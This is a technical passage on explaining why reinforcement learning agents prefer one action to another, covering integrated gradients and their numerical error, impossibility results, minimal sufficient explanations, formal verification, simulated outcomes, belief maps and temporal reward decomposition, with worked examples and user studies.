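A common remedy, which *FRInGe* (2026) reviews, is to average over many baselines, but this changes the question. Averaging the charts for b and c gives 3.75 for rooms and −1.25 for thoroughness, which add up to 2.5, the lead of plan a over the average score of the two alternatives. The averaged chart is a sensible answer to "why a and not something else?" Other kinds of averaging are harder to interpret. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) would average over baselines on the line from b to a. If it samples them evenly,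 their average score is 3.5, so the contributions add up to 0.5 instead of 2 and are no longer a sound explanation of the preference for a over b.

### Enough steps for the size of the gap

A computer usually estimates the average slopes from a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the line into m equal steps and average the slopes at the end of each. They report that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct value, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. Lin and colleagues used 30 steps in all three of their games.

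Too few steps can reverse the apparent preference. Suppose plan b is much more thorough, with predictions (1, 3.5). Its score is 3.5, so the robot prefers a by only 0.5, and the exact contributions are 6.75 for rooms and −6.25 for thoroughness. With two steps, the points are (2.5, 2.25) and (4, 1), which give estimated weights of 1.625 and 3.25 and contributions of 4.875 and −8.125. These contributions add up to −3.25, so the chart wrongly shows that the robot prefers b by 3.25.

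The error here is 7.5 divided by the number of steps. Fifteen steps give a total of zero, and 30 give 0.25, half the true gap. It takes 300 to come within 5%. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same pattern for its own version of the method, with the error roughly halving each time the number of steps doubled. Taking the slopes in the middle of each step gives the exact answer here with a single step, because both slopes change at a constant rate. This isn't true of most networks, but using the midpoint takes no extra computation.

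Anyone who presents such a chart should report the *residual*, which is the sum of the contributions minus the preference gap. Computing the gap requires only the two scores, so the check adds almost no computation. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the residual equals the error in estimating the integral for all the features together. If the residual is smaller than the gap, the sum at least has the right sign. A residual of 0.25 is negligible for a gap of 20 but not for the near-ties that are common in trained agents. *Causal Integrated Gradients* argues that its residuals are unlikely to matter because its tests use only the ranking of the features. A certificate of a preference depends on the sum, so this argument does not apply to it.

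A small residual does not prove that each contribution is accurate. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) points out that the residual is only a lower bound on the true error, since errors in different features can cancel. For the function x² + x − y² and the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact contributions are 2 and −1. Two steps give 2.5 and −1.5, which still add up to the correct total of 1. A second check is to double the number of steps and see whether the individual contributions change.

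Rescaling the bars to remove the residual is a bad idea because it can reverse their signs. In the two-step example with a gap of 0.5, it would turn 4.875 and −8.125 into −0.75 and 1.25, which add up to the gap but both have the wrong sign.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The impossibility theorems of Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) apply to integrated gradients because its contributions add up exactly to the change in the function's output from the baseline and, when the function is a sum of single-feature terms, each feature's contribution depends only on its own term.

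Suppose a reader sees the contributions for one input and wants to distinguish between two possible behaviours of the output, such as rising and falling, when one feature changes by up to some distance δ. Let p be the reader's worst-case chance of recognising a rising function, and q the worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. By the main theorem, p + q is at most 1, which a reader can also achieve by ignoring the chart and tossing a coin.

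The proof builds functions that behave in any desired way near the input but change farther away to produce any desired contribution. The earlier lander, with scores of 0, 4 and 3 at speeds 0, 1 and 2, got a contribution of +3 for speed 2 over speed 0. A second lander that gains 1.5 points per unit of speed gets the same +3. Going slightly faster than 2 would raise the second lander's score but lower the first's, if its downward trend from speed 1 to 2 continues.

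The theorem assumes that the baseline is more than δ away from the input on the feature in question, so that the function can bend between them. It also assumes that the set of possible functions includes functions that bend this way, so it does not apply to linear models.

This worst-case result does not imply that the bars always mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for one simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the contribution gives the wrong direction at least a quarter of the time but less than half. They also tested real networks, training ten on each of eight datasets. One task was to tell whether raising or lowering a feature, by up to 10% of its range, would give a higher output on average. Integrated gradients was close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The plain slope at the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method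 did well on images.

### Whether two real actions escape

Comparing two real actions avoids the theorem only when the question is where the 2-point gap between a and b comes from. The theorem still applies to questions about a third point, such as whether a slightly more thorough version of plan a would score higher. A chart comparing a with b cannot, in general, answer such questions.

The distance assumption fails for some preferences. Plans a and b differ by only 1 in thoroughness, so the theorem does not cover changes in thoroughness of 1 or more. But the bars may be uninformative even where the theorem does not apply. Plans a and c are equally thorough, which puts the baseline inside any distance δ, so the theorem never applies to thoroughness in that comparison. The bar for thoroughness is 0, but a zero bar means only that the feature did not distinguish these two actions. One more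 point of thoroughness would still add 4 to the score of plan a.

Running the function can answer such questions, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that enough evaluations always work if the function's steepness has a known limit. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 evaluations detect more than 90% of the cases where a small change matters, with no false alarms. These evaluations take little compute for an ESP agent, because the engineer can change the predictions and rerun only the combining function, without simulating the game. The result shows how the score would respond to a different prediction, but not whether any available action would lead to that prediction.

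More recent work suggests that the problem extends beyond exact sums. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it narrows down the set of functions that the model could plausibly be. They prove that the slope at a point is not informative when the model could be any differentiable function. This is compatible with Bilodeau and colleagues' earlier result that the slope is reliable for small enough changes, because the slope does not reveal how small the changes must be.

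Günther and colleagues also derive conditions under which explanations become informative, all of which involve knowledge beyond the explanation itself. An engineer who designs an ESP agent can supply some of this knowledge in advance. If the engineer designs the combining function so that cleaning more rooms can never lower the score, the reader knows the direction of that effect before seeing any bars. However, the agent may perform worse if the restriction is wrong.

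*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which applies to ranking features that carry nearly the same information. Equally good models can rank two such features in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same across models and order every pair. If a robot vacuum cleaner predicts both the rooms it will clean and the minutes it will spend cleaning, one training run may put most of the weight on rooms and the next on minutes. An explanation of one robot can still be correct, because it only has to describe that robot's scores. An engineer who wants to conclude that rooms matter more than minutes for the task itself should train several robots and compare their charts.

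## Shorter explanations that still guarantee the preference

A chart with one bar per feature becomes hard to read when there are many features. The larger Tug of War agent has 131 features, so an explanation of one preference can have up to 131 bars, even if only a few features determine the preference. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore proposed the *minimal sufficient explanation* (MSX), which keeps just enough of the reasons for the preferred action to outweigh all the reasons against it.

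### The smallest set of reasons that wins

Suppose the contributions to a preference for a over b, from either reward types or integrated gradients, are +5, +3, +1, −4 and −2. The preference gap is 3. The *disadvantage*, d, is the total size of the negative contributions, which is 6. The positive part of the MSX, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of positive contributions whose sum is greater than d. The +5 alone is not enough, but +5 and +3 sum to 8, so MSX⁺ is {5, 3} and the reader can ignore the +1.

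A computer finds this set by sorting the positive reasons and adding them from the largest down until the total exceeds d. No set of k reasons has a larger sum than the k largest, so if those fall short, every other set of k reasons does too. The method therefore always finds a smallest set. When several sets have that size, it finds the one with the largest sum, which is also how Juozapaitis and colleagues break ties. Sorting takes almost no time, even with 131 features.

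The negative part, MSX⁻, shows why MSX⁺ could not be shorter. Removing the smallest reason from MSX⁺ leaves a total of 8 − 3 = 5, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call the *just-insufficient advantage*, v. MSX⁻ is the smallest set of negative reasons whose total size is greater than v. The −4 is too small alone, but −4 and −2 total 6 in size, so MSX⁻ consists of these two. If MSX⁺ lost either of its reasons, they would outweigh the one that remained.

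Lin and colleagues extended the MSX to agents with non-linear combining functions and kept only the positive set. For their falling lander, landing alone guaranteed the preference for the main engine over the left engine, and velocity alone guaranteed the preference for the main engine over doing nothing.

An MSX is one set of reasons that would be enough, but the preference may not depend on every reason in it. If the +1 in the first example were +2, MSX⁺ would still be {5, 3}, but the preference would survive without the +3 because 5 + 2 is also greater than 6. An engineer can check whether a preference depends on a particular reason by comparing that reason's contribution with the gap. With the +2, the gap is 4, so only the loss of the +5 would reverse the preference.

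The length of an MSX also depends on how the designer divides the features. Suppose the +5 in the original example is for a safe landing, and the designer splits it into separate features for the left and right legs, worth 2.5 each. The agent's preference stays the same, but the positive reasons are now 3, 2.5, 2.5 and 1, so the MSX needs three reasons instead of two, and the reason that used to come second comes first.

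### Two cases where the definition needs care

With contributions of +4, +2 and −4, the disadvantage d is 4. The +4 alone only equals d, so MSX⁺ is {4, 2} and v is 4. MSX⁻ should then be a set of negative reasons whose total size exceeds 4, but the only negative reason has size 4, so there is no such set. This can happen because the definition of MSX⁺ ensures only that v is no greater than d, and here they are equal. A simple repair is to accept a total equal to v when no set exceeds it. MSX⁻ is then {4}, which correctly shows that the +4 alone would only produce a tie.

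The other case is a preference with no negative reasons. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both sets are then empty, which indicates that the agent scores a above b in every respect. But under their formula, MSX⁺ contains the single largest reason, because the disadvantage is 0 and the sum of an empty set, also 0, does not exceed it. Software needs an explicit rule for this case, and it would be best to state in words that nothing counted against the choice. A chart with no bars looks like an error, and a chart with one bar hides that fact.

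### What the short list hides

The shortened list does not meet Lin and colleagues' definition of soundness, although they describe the MSX as a way to simplify explanations "while remaining sound". The reasons in {5, 3} add up to 8, while the gap is 3. The MSX guarantees only which action has the higher score, and readers also need to know the disadvantage to check this.

Adding MSX⁻ does not always show the total disadvantage. Suppose the contributions are +10, −3, −3 and −3. MSX⁺ is {10}, and removing its only reason leaves v = 0, so a single −3 is enough for MSX⁻. A reader who sees +10 and −3 would think that action a leads by 7, when it leads by 1. Printing the total disadvantage next to the list ("10 against 9") solves this with one extra number.

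Small errors can also change which reasons are in the MSX. With contributions of +5, +3 and −4.9, the +5 alone is enough, but if the −4.9 becomes −5.1, the MSX needs both positive reasons. When the total of the positive reasons chosen is this close to the disadvantage, the number of reasons in the MSX may depend on training noise or on the number of steps used for integrated gradients.

### Assuming the worst about what is left out

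The MSX is sufficient only given the values the agent predicted. If the −2 in the first example were −5, the disadvantage would be 9 and {5, 3} would no longer be enough. Juozapaitis and colleagues chose this deliberately because the agent's preference depends on its actual predictions. A stricter standard requires the stated reasons to be enough whatever the values of the unstated ones.

The earliest version of the idea was close to this stricter standard. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explained the recommendations of planning systems, which calculate the best policy from a known model instead of learning from experience. Their method divides an action's value into terms, one for each value that each part of the reward can take. A term is the reward, r, times the *occupancy frequency*, λ, which is the discounted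 number of times the system expects to receive that reward. For any term that the explanation leaves out, the method replaces the reward with the lowest value that this part of the reward can have:

V = Σ_included λ_i r_i + Σ_omitted λ_i r_i^min

The explanation is sufficient if V is still greater than the value of every other action. To make it as short as possible, the method includes terms in decreasing order of how much they raise V.

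For the original vacuum cleaner, Khan and colleagues' method gives a longer explanation than an MSX. Docking had an advantage of +1.8 on stranding and −0.4 on cleaning, so MSX⁺ contains only stranding. Khan and colleagues' method has to show that docking, with a value of 3.6, beats cleaning first, with a value of 2.2. Over two steps with a discount factor of 0.9, the expected discounted count of "not stranded" is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, with a reward of 0 each time. The explanation has to include "not stranded" even though it adds nothing to the score, because the method would otherwise assume the worst reward, −10, and subtract 19. It also has to include the clean kitchen, because without its 3.6 the total would be 0.

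Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this stricter approach produces larger explanations. It also does not cover every possible case, because it assumes the worst about the omitted rewards but keeps the frequencies that the system calculated for them.

The explanations were nevertheless short in the two systems that Khan and colleagues tested. One recommended pairs of elective courses to university students, using a model based on the records of 14,000 undergraduates. Its explanations could have up to four terms, but 134 of 182 needed one and the other 48 needed two. The second system prompted people with dementia while they washed their hands. It had 19 possible terms, and in 382 randomly chosen situations the explanations needed between two and six, averaging about three. Explanations tended to be longer when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best. In the course system,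 the second-best action had on average 46% of the best action's value when one term was enough, and 81% when the explanation needed two.

Once the best policy and the second-best action were known, computing an explanation on a laptop of the time took about one second for courses and four for handwashing. Most of the work is computing the occupancy frequencies, which generally takes time that grows with the cube of the number of states. The course system had 117.4 million states, so Khan and colleagues grouped states with identical values to make the computation manageable.

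Their software presented the terms in fixed sentences. One of these called a frequency "as high as any other action" whenever it was the highest but less than twice the next highest. A student could easily read this as a tie even when the recommended courses were clearly more likely to lead to graduation.

### Proving that the action cannot change

Explanations with a full worst-case guarantee come from *formal verification*, the use of mathematical proof to check what a program can do. They are about the agent's inputs instead of its predictions or rewards. A set of inputs E explains why a network N chose action a in state s if

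for every state x: if x_i = s_i for all i in E, then N(x) = a

A set of inputs E is a sufficient explanation if fixing their values guarantees the action, whatever values the other inputs take. Suppose the vacuum cleaner's network receives the battery level, the distance to the dock and the amount of dirt. If the cleaner docks at a battery level of 5% for every possible distance and amount of dirt, the battery level alone is a sufficient explanation.

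A program called a *verifier* tests a candidate set E by searching for a counterexample, a state that matches s on the inputs in E but leads to a different action. If the verifier proves that none exists, E is sufficient. Deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case.

The usual way to shorten the explanation is to start with all the inputs fixed and free them one at a time, keeping an input fixed only if freeing it could change the action. The result is *minimal*, meaning that no input can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three inputs in which the first two form a minimal explanation, although the third alone would be enough. Sorting finds the smallest set for an MSX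 because its reasons add up. In a network, the effect of fixing one input depends on which others are fixed, so there is no single ranking.

A computer can find the smallest explanation by first looking for sets of inputs that could change the action if they were free to vary. Every sufficient explanation must fix at least one input from each of these sets, so the smallest explanation is the smallest collection with an input from every set.

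Bassan and colleagues extended these proofs from single decisions to sequences of actions. The explanation of a sequence lists the inputs to fix at each step. They tested several methods for finding such explanations on agents that move through a small grid with obstacles. Each state had eight inputs and each sequence had up to 14 steps, so there were up to 112 input values to choose from. The table gives each method's averages over those of the 931 sequences that it finished within the time limit.

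| Method | Guarantee besides sufficiency | Time | Values in the explanation | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest set for each step separately | None for the whole sequence | 4 s | 35 | 98.3% |
| Free inputs with all steps in one large network | Minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Free inputs one step at a time | Minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| Work back from sets that could change an action | Smallest | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

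Going one step at a time is fast because the later steps stay fixed while the verifier works on the current one, so it checks only one action and needs only one copy of the network. Methods that guarantee a minimal set can still produce explanations of very different sizes, such as the averages of 33 and 18.

The drop from 35 values to 7 shows how much impossible situations can lengthen an explanation. When the verifier treats every step separately, it has to consider every position on the grid at each one. When it is also given how each move changes the state, fixing a position at the start determines many later positions. In one eight-step sequence, part of the agent's location at the first step and one sensor reading at the sixth, 5 of 64 values in total, were enough to force the whole path. Bassan and colleagues also report that faster methods without proofs often gave explanations that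 did not force the actions.

For a greedy agent, a proof of this kind shows that action a has a higher score than every other action in all the matching states. If the question is only why the agent preferred a to b, the verifier could check just that Q̂(x,a) stays above Q̂(x,b). This is a weaker requirement, so the smallest explanation can only get shorter or stay the same. (The agents in the grid learned with PPO, an actor–critic method, so the proofs in that study were about the actor's choices and not about action values.)

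Even a perfect proof doesn't show how strongly the agent prefers an action or why. For example, "the battery is at 5%" doesn't show whether the robot docked to avoid getting stranded or because its designer rewarded charging. An engineer could address this by running the verifier on the combining function of an ESP agent, with the predicted outcomes as its inputs. The explanation would then be about predicted outcomes, and the verifier would have a smaller network to search.

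The main obstacle to using these proofs on larger agents is the amount of computation they need. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites a result that the computation needed to verify a network grows exponentially with its number of parameters. In the study's tests, which used 500 random checks per task on a range of policies, the more interpretable policies took much less time to verify. For Lunar Lander, a useful check would be whether the agent could ever push towards the ground when it is already close to it. According to the study, designing checks that cover all the risks is an open problem.

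*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) reduces the computation needed by starting with a much smaller version of the network. The method constructs this version so that any explanation sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. It then restores detail where necessary until the explanation is minimal. A user who runs out of time can stop early and still have a sufficient explanation, although it may be longer than necessary. The paper reports that the method is substantially faster than earlier methods for explaining network predictions.

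*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) compares several kinds of verifier for trained agents. Some check a single step, while others check several steps or calculate probabilities. The survey describes a trade-off between the strength of the guarantee and the range of properties that a verifier can express. An agent that plays from images has thousands of inputs instead of eight, so the times in the table are a poor guide to how long its explanations would take.

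### What people learn from them

Khan and colleagues tested their explanations on 37 computer science students, who each rated three of them. In 59% of the 111 ratings, the students could understand the explanation without further information, and in 71% they said it helped them decide. They initially disagreed with the recommended courses 26 times, and the explanation changed their minds in nine of those cases. These numbers measure how satisfying and persuasive the explanations were, not how well the students understood the system. When asked which explanations were most convincing, 11% chose the system's alone, 32% a human adviser's alone, and 57% wanted both.

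Many of the students also asked why the recommended courses were better than the ones they had in mind, so Khan and colleagues extended the system to show the same terms for both options. An MSX summarises this kind of comparison between two actions.

A comparison with something familiar can shorten an explanation, but the reader then has to remember what the comparison refers to. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this trade-off. Participants memorised the simple policy of a maze player called Alice, then used a decision tree to predict a second player's moves. Every branch ended in a move in the complete version, whereas some branches in the contrastive version ended with an instruction to do what Alice would do. Small trees had four or five endings, and large ones had nine or ten.

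The researchers recruited 87 people online and excluded 36 who failed the practice questions, leaving 51. People answered significantly faster with complete trees of either size than with large contrastive trees. Their speed did not differ significantly between small contrastive trees and large complete ones. They also found small complete trees easier than contrastive trees of either size. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% across the trees and did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation.

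Contrast therefore didn't help even when it halved the size of the explanation. However, Narayanan and colleagues compared two whole policies, and generated the second player's policy from random rules. A chart that compares two actions shows both sides of the comparison, so the reader has nothing to memorise. An MSX with no negative reasons is more like the trees that refer to Alice, because its reader has to remember that the chart leaves out a disadvantage.

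The evidence for full charts is more encouraging. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* compared 124 people in four groups. One group saw bars for each reward type, another saw maps of the parts of the image that mattered to the agent, a third saw both, and the last saw neither. The group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither (p = 0.005). People who saw the bars also did significantly better than those who didn't. The effect of the maps was weaker and could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.086).

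*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* tested reward bars on agents with different priorities. After screening, 127 people judged agents that drove on a highway and 159 judged agents that played Ms. Pac-Man. Some saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without them. The researchers chose the moments to show either at random or with a method that picks states where the choice of action matters most. Participants then said which of two reward types an agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent.

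People who saw the bars did significantly better in both games. For one driving agent, which earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, 55% of people ranked the two correctly when they saw bars for important moments, and 44% did when they saw bars for random moments. With videos alone, the figures were 26% and 18%, both below the one third expected from guessing randomly among the three answers. Yet people who saw bars were no more satisfied or confident than people who watched the videos of important moments, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out whether it works.

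The researchers acknowledge that the task suited the bars very well. In Ms. Pac-Man, they decided which answers were correct partly from the agents' action values, and the bars showed parts of those values. People could therefore answer correctly by reading the bars, without being able to predict what the agent would do. The agents had also learned with HRA, so each bar could be based on a different future from the one the agent would bring about.

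None of these studies compared an MSX with its full chart, and the highway and Ms. Pac-Man charts had only three or four reward types, too few to need shortening. Shortening a chart might worsen people's understanding of the agent. In the music study by Kulesza and colleagues, truthful but incomplete explanations led to some of the worst understanding. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the full chart, the MSX, or the MSX with the total disadvantage, and asking what would happen if one contribution changed. With contributions of +10, −3, −3 and −3, losing 2 points from the +10 would reverse the preference, but someone who saw only +10 and −3 could not know that.

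## Explanations computed from outcomes after training

Most trained agents compute only a score for each action, not reward types or named predictions. To explain such an agent without replacing it, someone can still find out what happens after each action and compare the results.

### Simulating both choices

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, take this approach. Their example agent has to cross a grid to a goal while avoiding traps, a monster and a forest. A user asks why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method uses a model of how actions change the state to simulate two policies, the agent's own and an alternative that follows the user's suggestion. (If the designer has no such model, a separate program can learn one.) It then translates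 both paths into events, such as being in the forest or next to the monster, and lists the events that occur only on the agent's path.

Van der Waa and colleagues create the alternative policy by adding a bonus to the agent's scores for the suggested actions. The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the alternative gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. The bonus has to be larger than the preference gap, or the simulated agent won't take the suggested actions. Their formula uses the difference in immediate reward, which is zero when both steps earn the same, so an engineer should check that the simulated path follows the suggestion. Explaining a single action preference needs no bonus, because the simulation can take the rejected action once and then follow the usual policy.

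When an action can have several results, the method can follow the most probable one at each step. For the original vacuum cleaner, this would hide the reason it docked. Cleaning first has a one-in-five chance of leaving the robot stranded, so on the most probable path it cleans the kitchen and gets home. Both paths include a clean kitchen, and the list of differences would omit stranding, which contributed 1.8 to a gap of 1.4. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the method could instead model all the possible paths with their probabilities, which would include the risk of stranding.

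In a survey, 82 people looked at example explanations and said which helped them most. They tended to prefer those that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test what they had understood.

### A treasure that is no longer there

Nothing ties these simulated outcomes to the agent's own scores, so Lin and colleagues do not consider such explanations sound. They add that running simulations whenever someone wants an explanation can take substantial resources or be impossible.

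Suppose an agent is at a fork. During training, going left led to a chest worth 10 on the next step, and going right led to a coin worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent learned scores of 9 and 3.6. After training ended, someone emptied the chest. The agent still goes left, because it prefers left by 5.4.

As with the vacuum cleaner's improved battery, a simulation gives correct results but doesn't explain the agent's choice. It shows that going right is now better by 3.6, but the agent went left because its score for going left still includes the treasure.

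The simulation is still a useful test of the scores. The agent's score for going left is 9 and the simulated value is 0, so the score is too high by 9. But this error does not show where the 9 came from, because an agent that never saw a treasure could have the same error if its network overestimated the left path.

A learned model of the task can make this more confusing. If it learned from the same episodes as the agent, it may also predict a full chest. The explanation would then match the agent's expectation, but only because both came from the same outdated experience. Updating the model would change the explanation, even though the agent's scores stayed the same.

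### Two futures with the same score

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that it is impossible in general to work out what an agent expects from its scores. In the paper's example, an agent starts at a junction with two routes, and each route ends in a choice between a reward of 2 and a reward of 1. Without discounting, the best score at the junction is 2 by either route, so someone who sees only that score cannot tell which route the agent expects to take. The paper calls this problem *value ambiguity* and states its theorem for any task with more than one optimal policy.

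In this example, someone who has the scores for every state and a map of the routes can still work out what follows each action, because the agent will take the higher-scoring option at the end of the route.

Suppose a robot at a closed door can open it or leave, and leaving earns 1. The kitchen and the study each contain an object worth 2. One robot trained in a house where the door leads to the kitchen, and another in a house where it leads to the study. Both also practised in each room separately. Without discounting, both robots have learned a score of 2 for opening the door, 1 for leaving, and 2 for picking up the object in either room. Their scores are identical in every state, even though one robot expects the door to lead to the kitchen and the other expects it to lead to the study. No method that uses only the scores can therefore give the right answer for both.

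If the house had not changed since training, a map of it would give the answer, so the missing information matters most when the agent's expectations are wrong or out of date. Those are also the cases where simulation gives misleading results.

### Recording expected visits during training

Yau and colleagues save the missing information while the agent learns. For every state and action, their method stores a *belief map*, H(s,a), which estimates how many times the agent will take each action in each state from then on. Later visits count for less, as later rewards do.

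Whenever Q-learning updates a score, the method updates the map in the same way. If α is the learning rate and a′ is the highest-scoring action in the next state s′, the two updates are

Q̂(s,a) ← (1 − α)Q̂(s,a) + α(r + γQ̂(s′,a′))

H(s,a) ← (1 − α)H(s,a) + α(1_s,a + γH(s′,a′))

where 1_s,a stands for one visit to the current state and action. Let H(s,a)[x,u] be the expected number of times the agent takes action u in state x, and R(x,u) the reward for doing so. The map is *consistent* with the score if

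Σ_x,u H(s,a)[x,u] × R(x,u) = Q̂(s,a)

The equation holds throughout training, even while the scores are badly wrong. The scores and the maps all start at zero, so they are consistent at first. If they are consistent before an update, they are also consistent after it, because multiplying every visit in the second rule by its reward gives the first rule.

For example, suppose the agent at the fork has a learning rate of 0.5. The first time it opens the chest, its score for opening rises from 0 to 5, and the map for opening records 0.5 visits to the chest. The next time it goes left at the fork, its score for going left rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, and the map for going left records 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225 visits to the chest. Multiplying 0.225 by the treasure's reward of 10 gives 2.25, which is exactly how much the treasure has added to the score so far. However, 0.225 is a poor prediction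 of the discounted number of visits, which is 0.9.

By the end of training, the map for going left contains 0.9 visits to the chest, and the map for going right contains 0.9 visits to the coin. Multiplying by the rewards gives contributions of +9 and −3.6, which add up to the gap of 5.4. This is a sound explanation by Lin and colleagues' definition, with the differences in expected visits as its features and the rewards as its weights. It shows the mistaken expectation that the simulation did not reveal, if the engineer uses the chest's old reward of 10.

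Unlike the GVFs built into an ESP agent, the map plays no part in choosing the action. It is tied to the scores because both go through the same updates. The consistency equation alone is a weaker guarantee. In the example of the two houses, a map that leads to the kitchen and one that leads to the study both give a score of 2, so either map would satisfy the equation for either robot. Yau and colleagues used the equation to check their software. It is good for finding bugs, but it could not reveal a swap of the two robots' maps.

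The equation also requires each action in each state to have a fixed reward. Suppose the agent kept learning after someone emptied the chest. One more visit would lower its score for opening the chest from 10 to 5, but the map would still contain one visit. Multiplying that visit by the old reward of 10 or the new reward of 0 doesn't give 5. The designer could fix this by recording visits to a full chest and an empty chest separately, which would give half a visit to each.

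Belief maps can take up a lot of memory. A taxi task with 500 states and 6 actions needs 3,000 scores, but a full set of maps has 3,000 entries for each score, or 9 million in total. An engineer cannot calculate the maps from a finished agent alone. But the maps do not affect what the agent learns, so an engineer with a complete training log could rebuild them by replaying every update.

The proof does not cover agents that use neural networks. Their networks start with random weights instead of zeros, and a separate network has to learn the maps. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to make harmful "corrections" to an agent or to hold the wrong party responsible for an accident.

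### Blackjack, a pole and a taxi

Yau and colleagues tested belief maps on three small tasks. The first was a simplified blackjack in which the player can only take another card ("hit") or stop ("stick"). The reward depends on the dealer's cards, so they added four final states, such as "stuck and lost", to give each outcome a fixed reward. When the agent had 10 points and the dealer showed a 7, the agent's map for hitting showed that it expected to keep taking cards until it had a high total. The map peaked at 20 because all the face cards are worth 10.

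They also trained a weaker agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. When it had 7 points, its belief map differed from a simulation of its play. The map showed that the agent overestimated its chance of eventually going over 21 if it hit, which explained why it tended to stick too early. This is a real case of the problem in the treasure example, because a simulation with fairly dealt cards would not show this overestimate.

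A difference between the map and a simulation does not always mean the agent is mistaken. In Cart Pole, the simulation produced a single path, while the map was much more spread out. Yau and colleagues had sorted positions and speeds into 162 coarse states. The simulator started from one precise position, but the agent's map had to cover every position in the same coarse state. Small differences grow quickly in this task.

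In the taxi task, the agent drives to a passenger, picks them up and takes them to a destination. Early in a trip, its map showed several possible routes overlaid, which narrowed to one as the taxi approached the destination. In one position, the agent scored moving east at 7.71 and moving south at 7.08, and the two actions' maps showed different routes. Yau and colleagues describe the routes as equally good. If they are, the gap of 0.64 came from incomplete learning, and the consistent maps would reproduce this error in their contributions.

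For these comparisons, Yau and colleagues scaled the maps to between 0 and 1, so the published pictures do not add up to the preference gap. The supplement to *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) gives the unscaled difference H(s,a) − H(s,b), which does add up to the gap after multiplying each entry by its reward. Yau and colleagues say their method best suits tasks with few states that are easy to draw. For larger tasks, they suggest recording visits to named concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess. The sum would then equal the score only if the concepts determined the reward.

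### When the agent expects each reward

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* introduces a more compact record, *temporal reward decomposition* (TRD). The agent's network outputs a list for each action instead of a single score. The list contains the expected discounted reward at each of the next N steps and a final entry for all the reward after that. The agent adds up each list and chooses the action with the highest total.

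In the paper's example, a drone can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. The discount factor is 0.95.

| Step | Down | Up | Advantage of down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | +0.90 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0 | +0.86 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 3.26 | −2.45 |
| Total | 3.52 | 3.26 | +0.26 |

The two routes give the same reward before discounting, so the drone prefers to fly down only because the coins come sooner. The values in the last column add up to the preference gap, so they are a sound explanation with every weight equal to 1. They show when the drone expects reward but not what the reward is for. A chart of reward types would separate the coins from the chest but leave out the timing, and the paper suggests combining the two methods.

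The agent learns its list by shifting the next state's list by one place. After each step, it moves the first entry towards the reward just received. It moves each later entry towards γ times the entry one place earlier in the list for s′ and a′, where a′ is the action with the highest total. The final entry's target also includes the reward that has moved beyond the Nth step. These targets add up to r + γQ̂(s′,a′), the ordinary Q-learning target. When the researchers trained the network on the total alone, it did not learn the correct entries, which is unsurprising because many lists have the same total.

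To apply TRD to existing Atari agents, the researchers used each one as a teacher for a new agent. The new agent trained for 1 million steps on stored experience and then for 4 million steps in the game, with a penalty for choosing differently from its teacher. In one run per game, the new agents scored higher than their teachers: 399 versus 387 on Breakout, 1,444 versus 1,324 on Space Invaders, and 2,756 versus 2,433 on Ms. Pac-Man. Training was about 10% slower than for an ordinary DQN.

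The resulting lists explain the new agent's preferences, which may differ from its teacher's. The paper reports that the average squared difference between the two agents' scores became small, but this does not show how often they prefer the same action, especially when actions have nearly equal scores. Retraining can also remove the mistake that an engineer wants to explain. If the agent at the fork taught a new agent after someone had emptied the chest, the new agent would gradually learn that the chest was empty.

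The lists do help to explain why gaps are often small. In one Seaquest position, the agent expected an early reward if it fired and a similar reward slightly later if it waited, with little difference after that. If it did not fire now, it expected to fire soon anyway. With a discount factor of 0.99, delaying a reward of 1 by four steps costs about 0.04, which is also roughly the average gap between the two best actions for the Seaquest agent mentioned earlier. (The paper's charts of expected rewards leave out the discount, so a reader has to apply it again before adding up the bars.)

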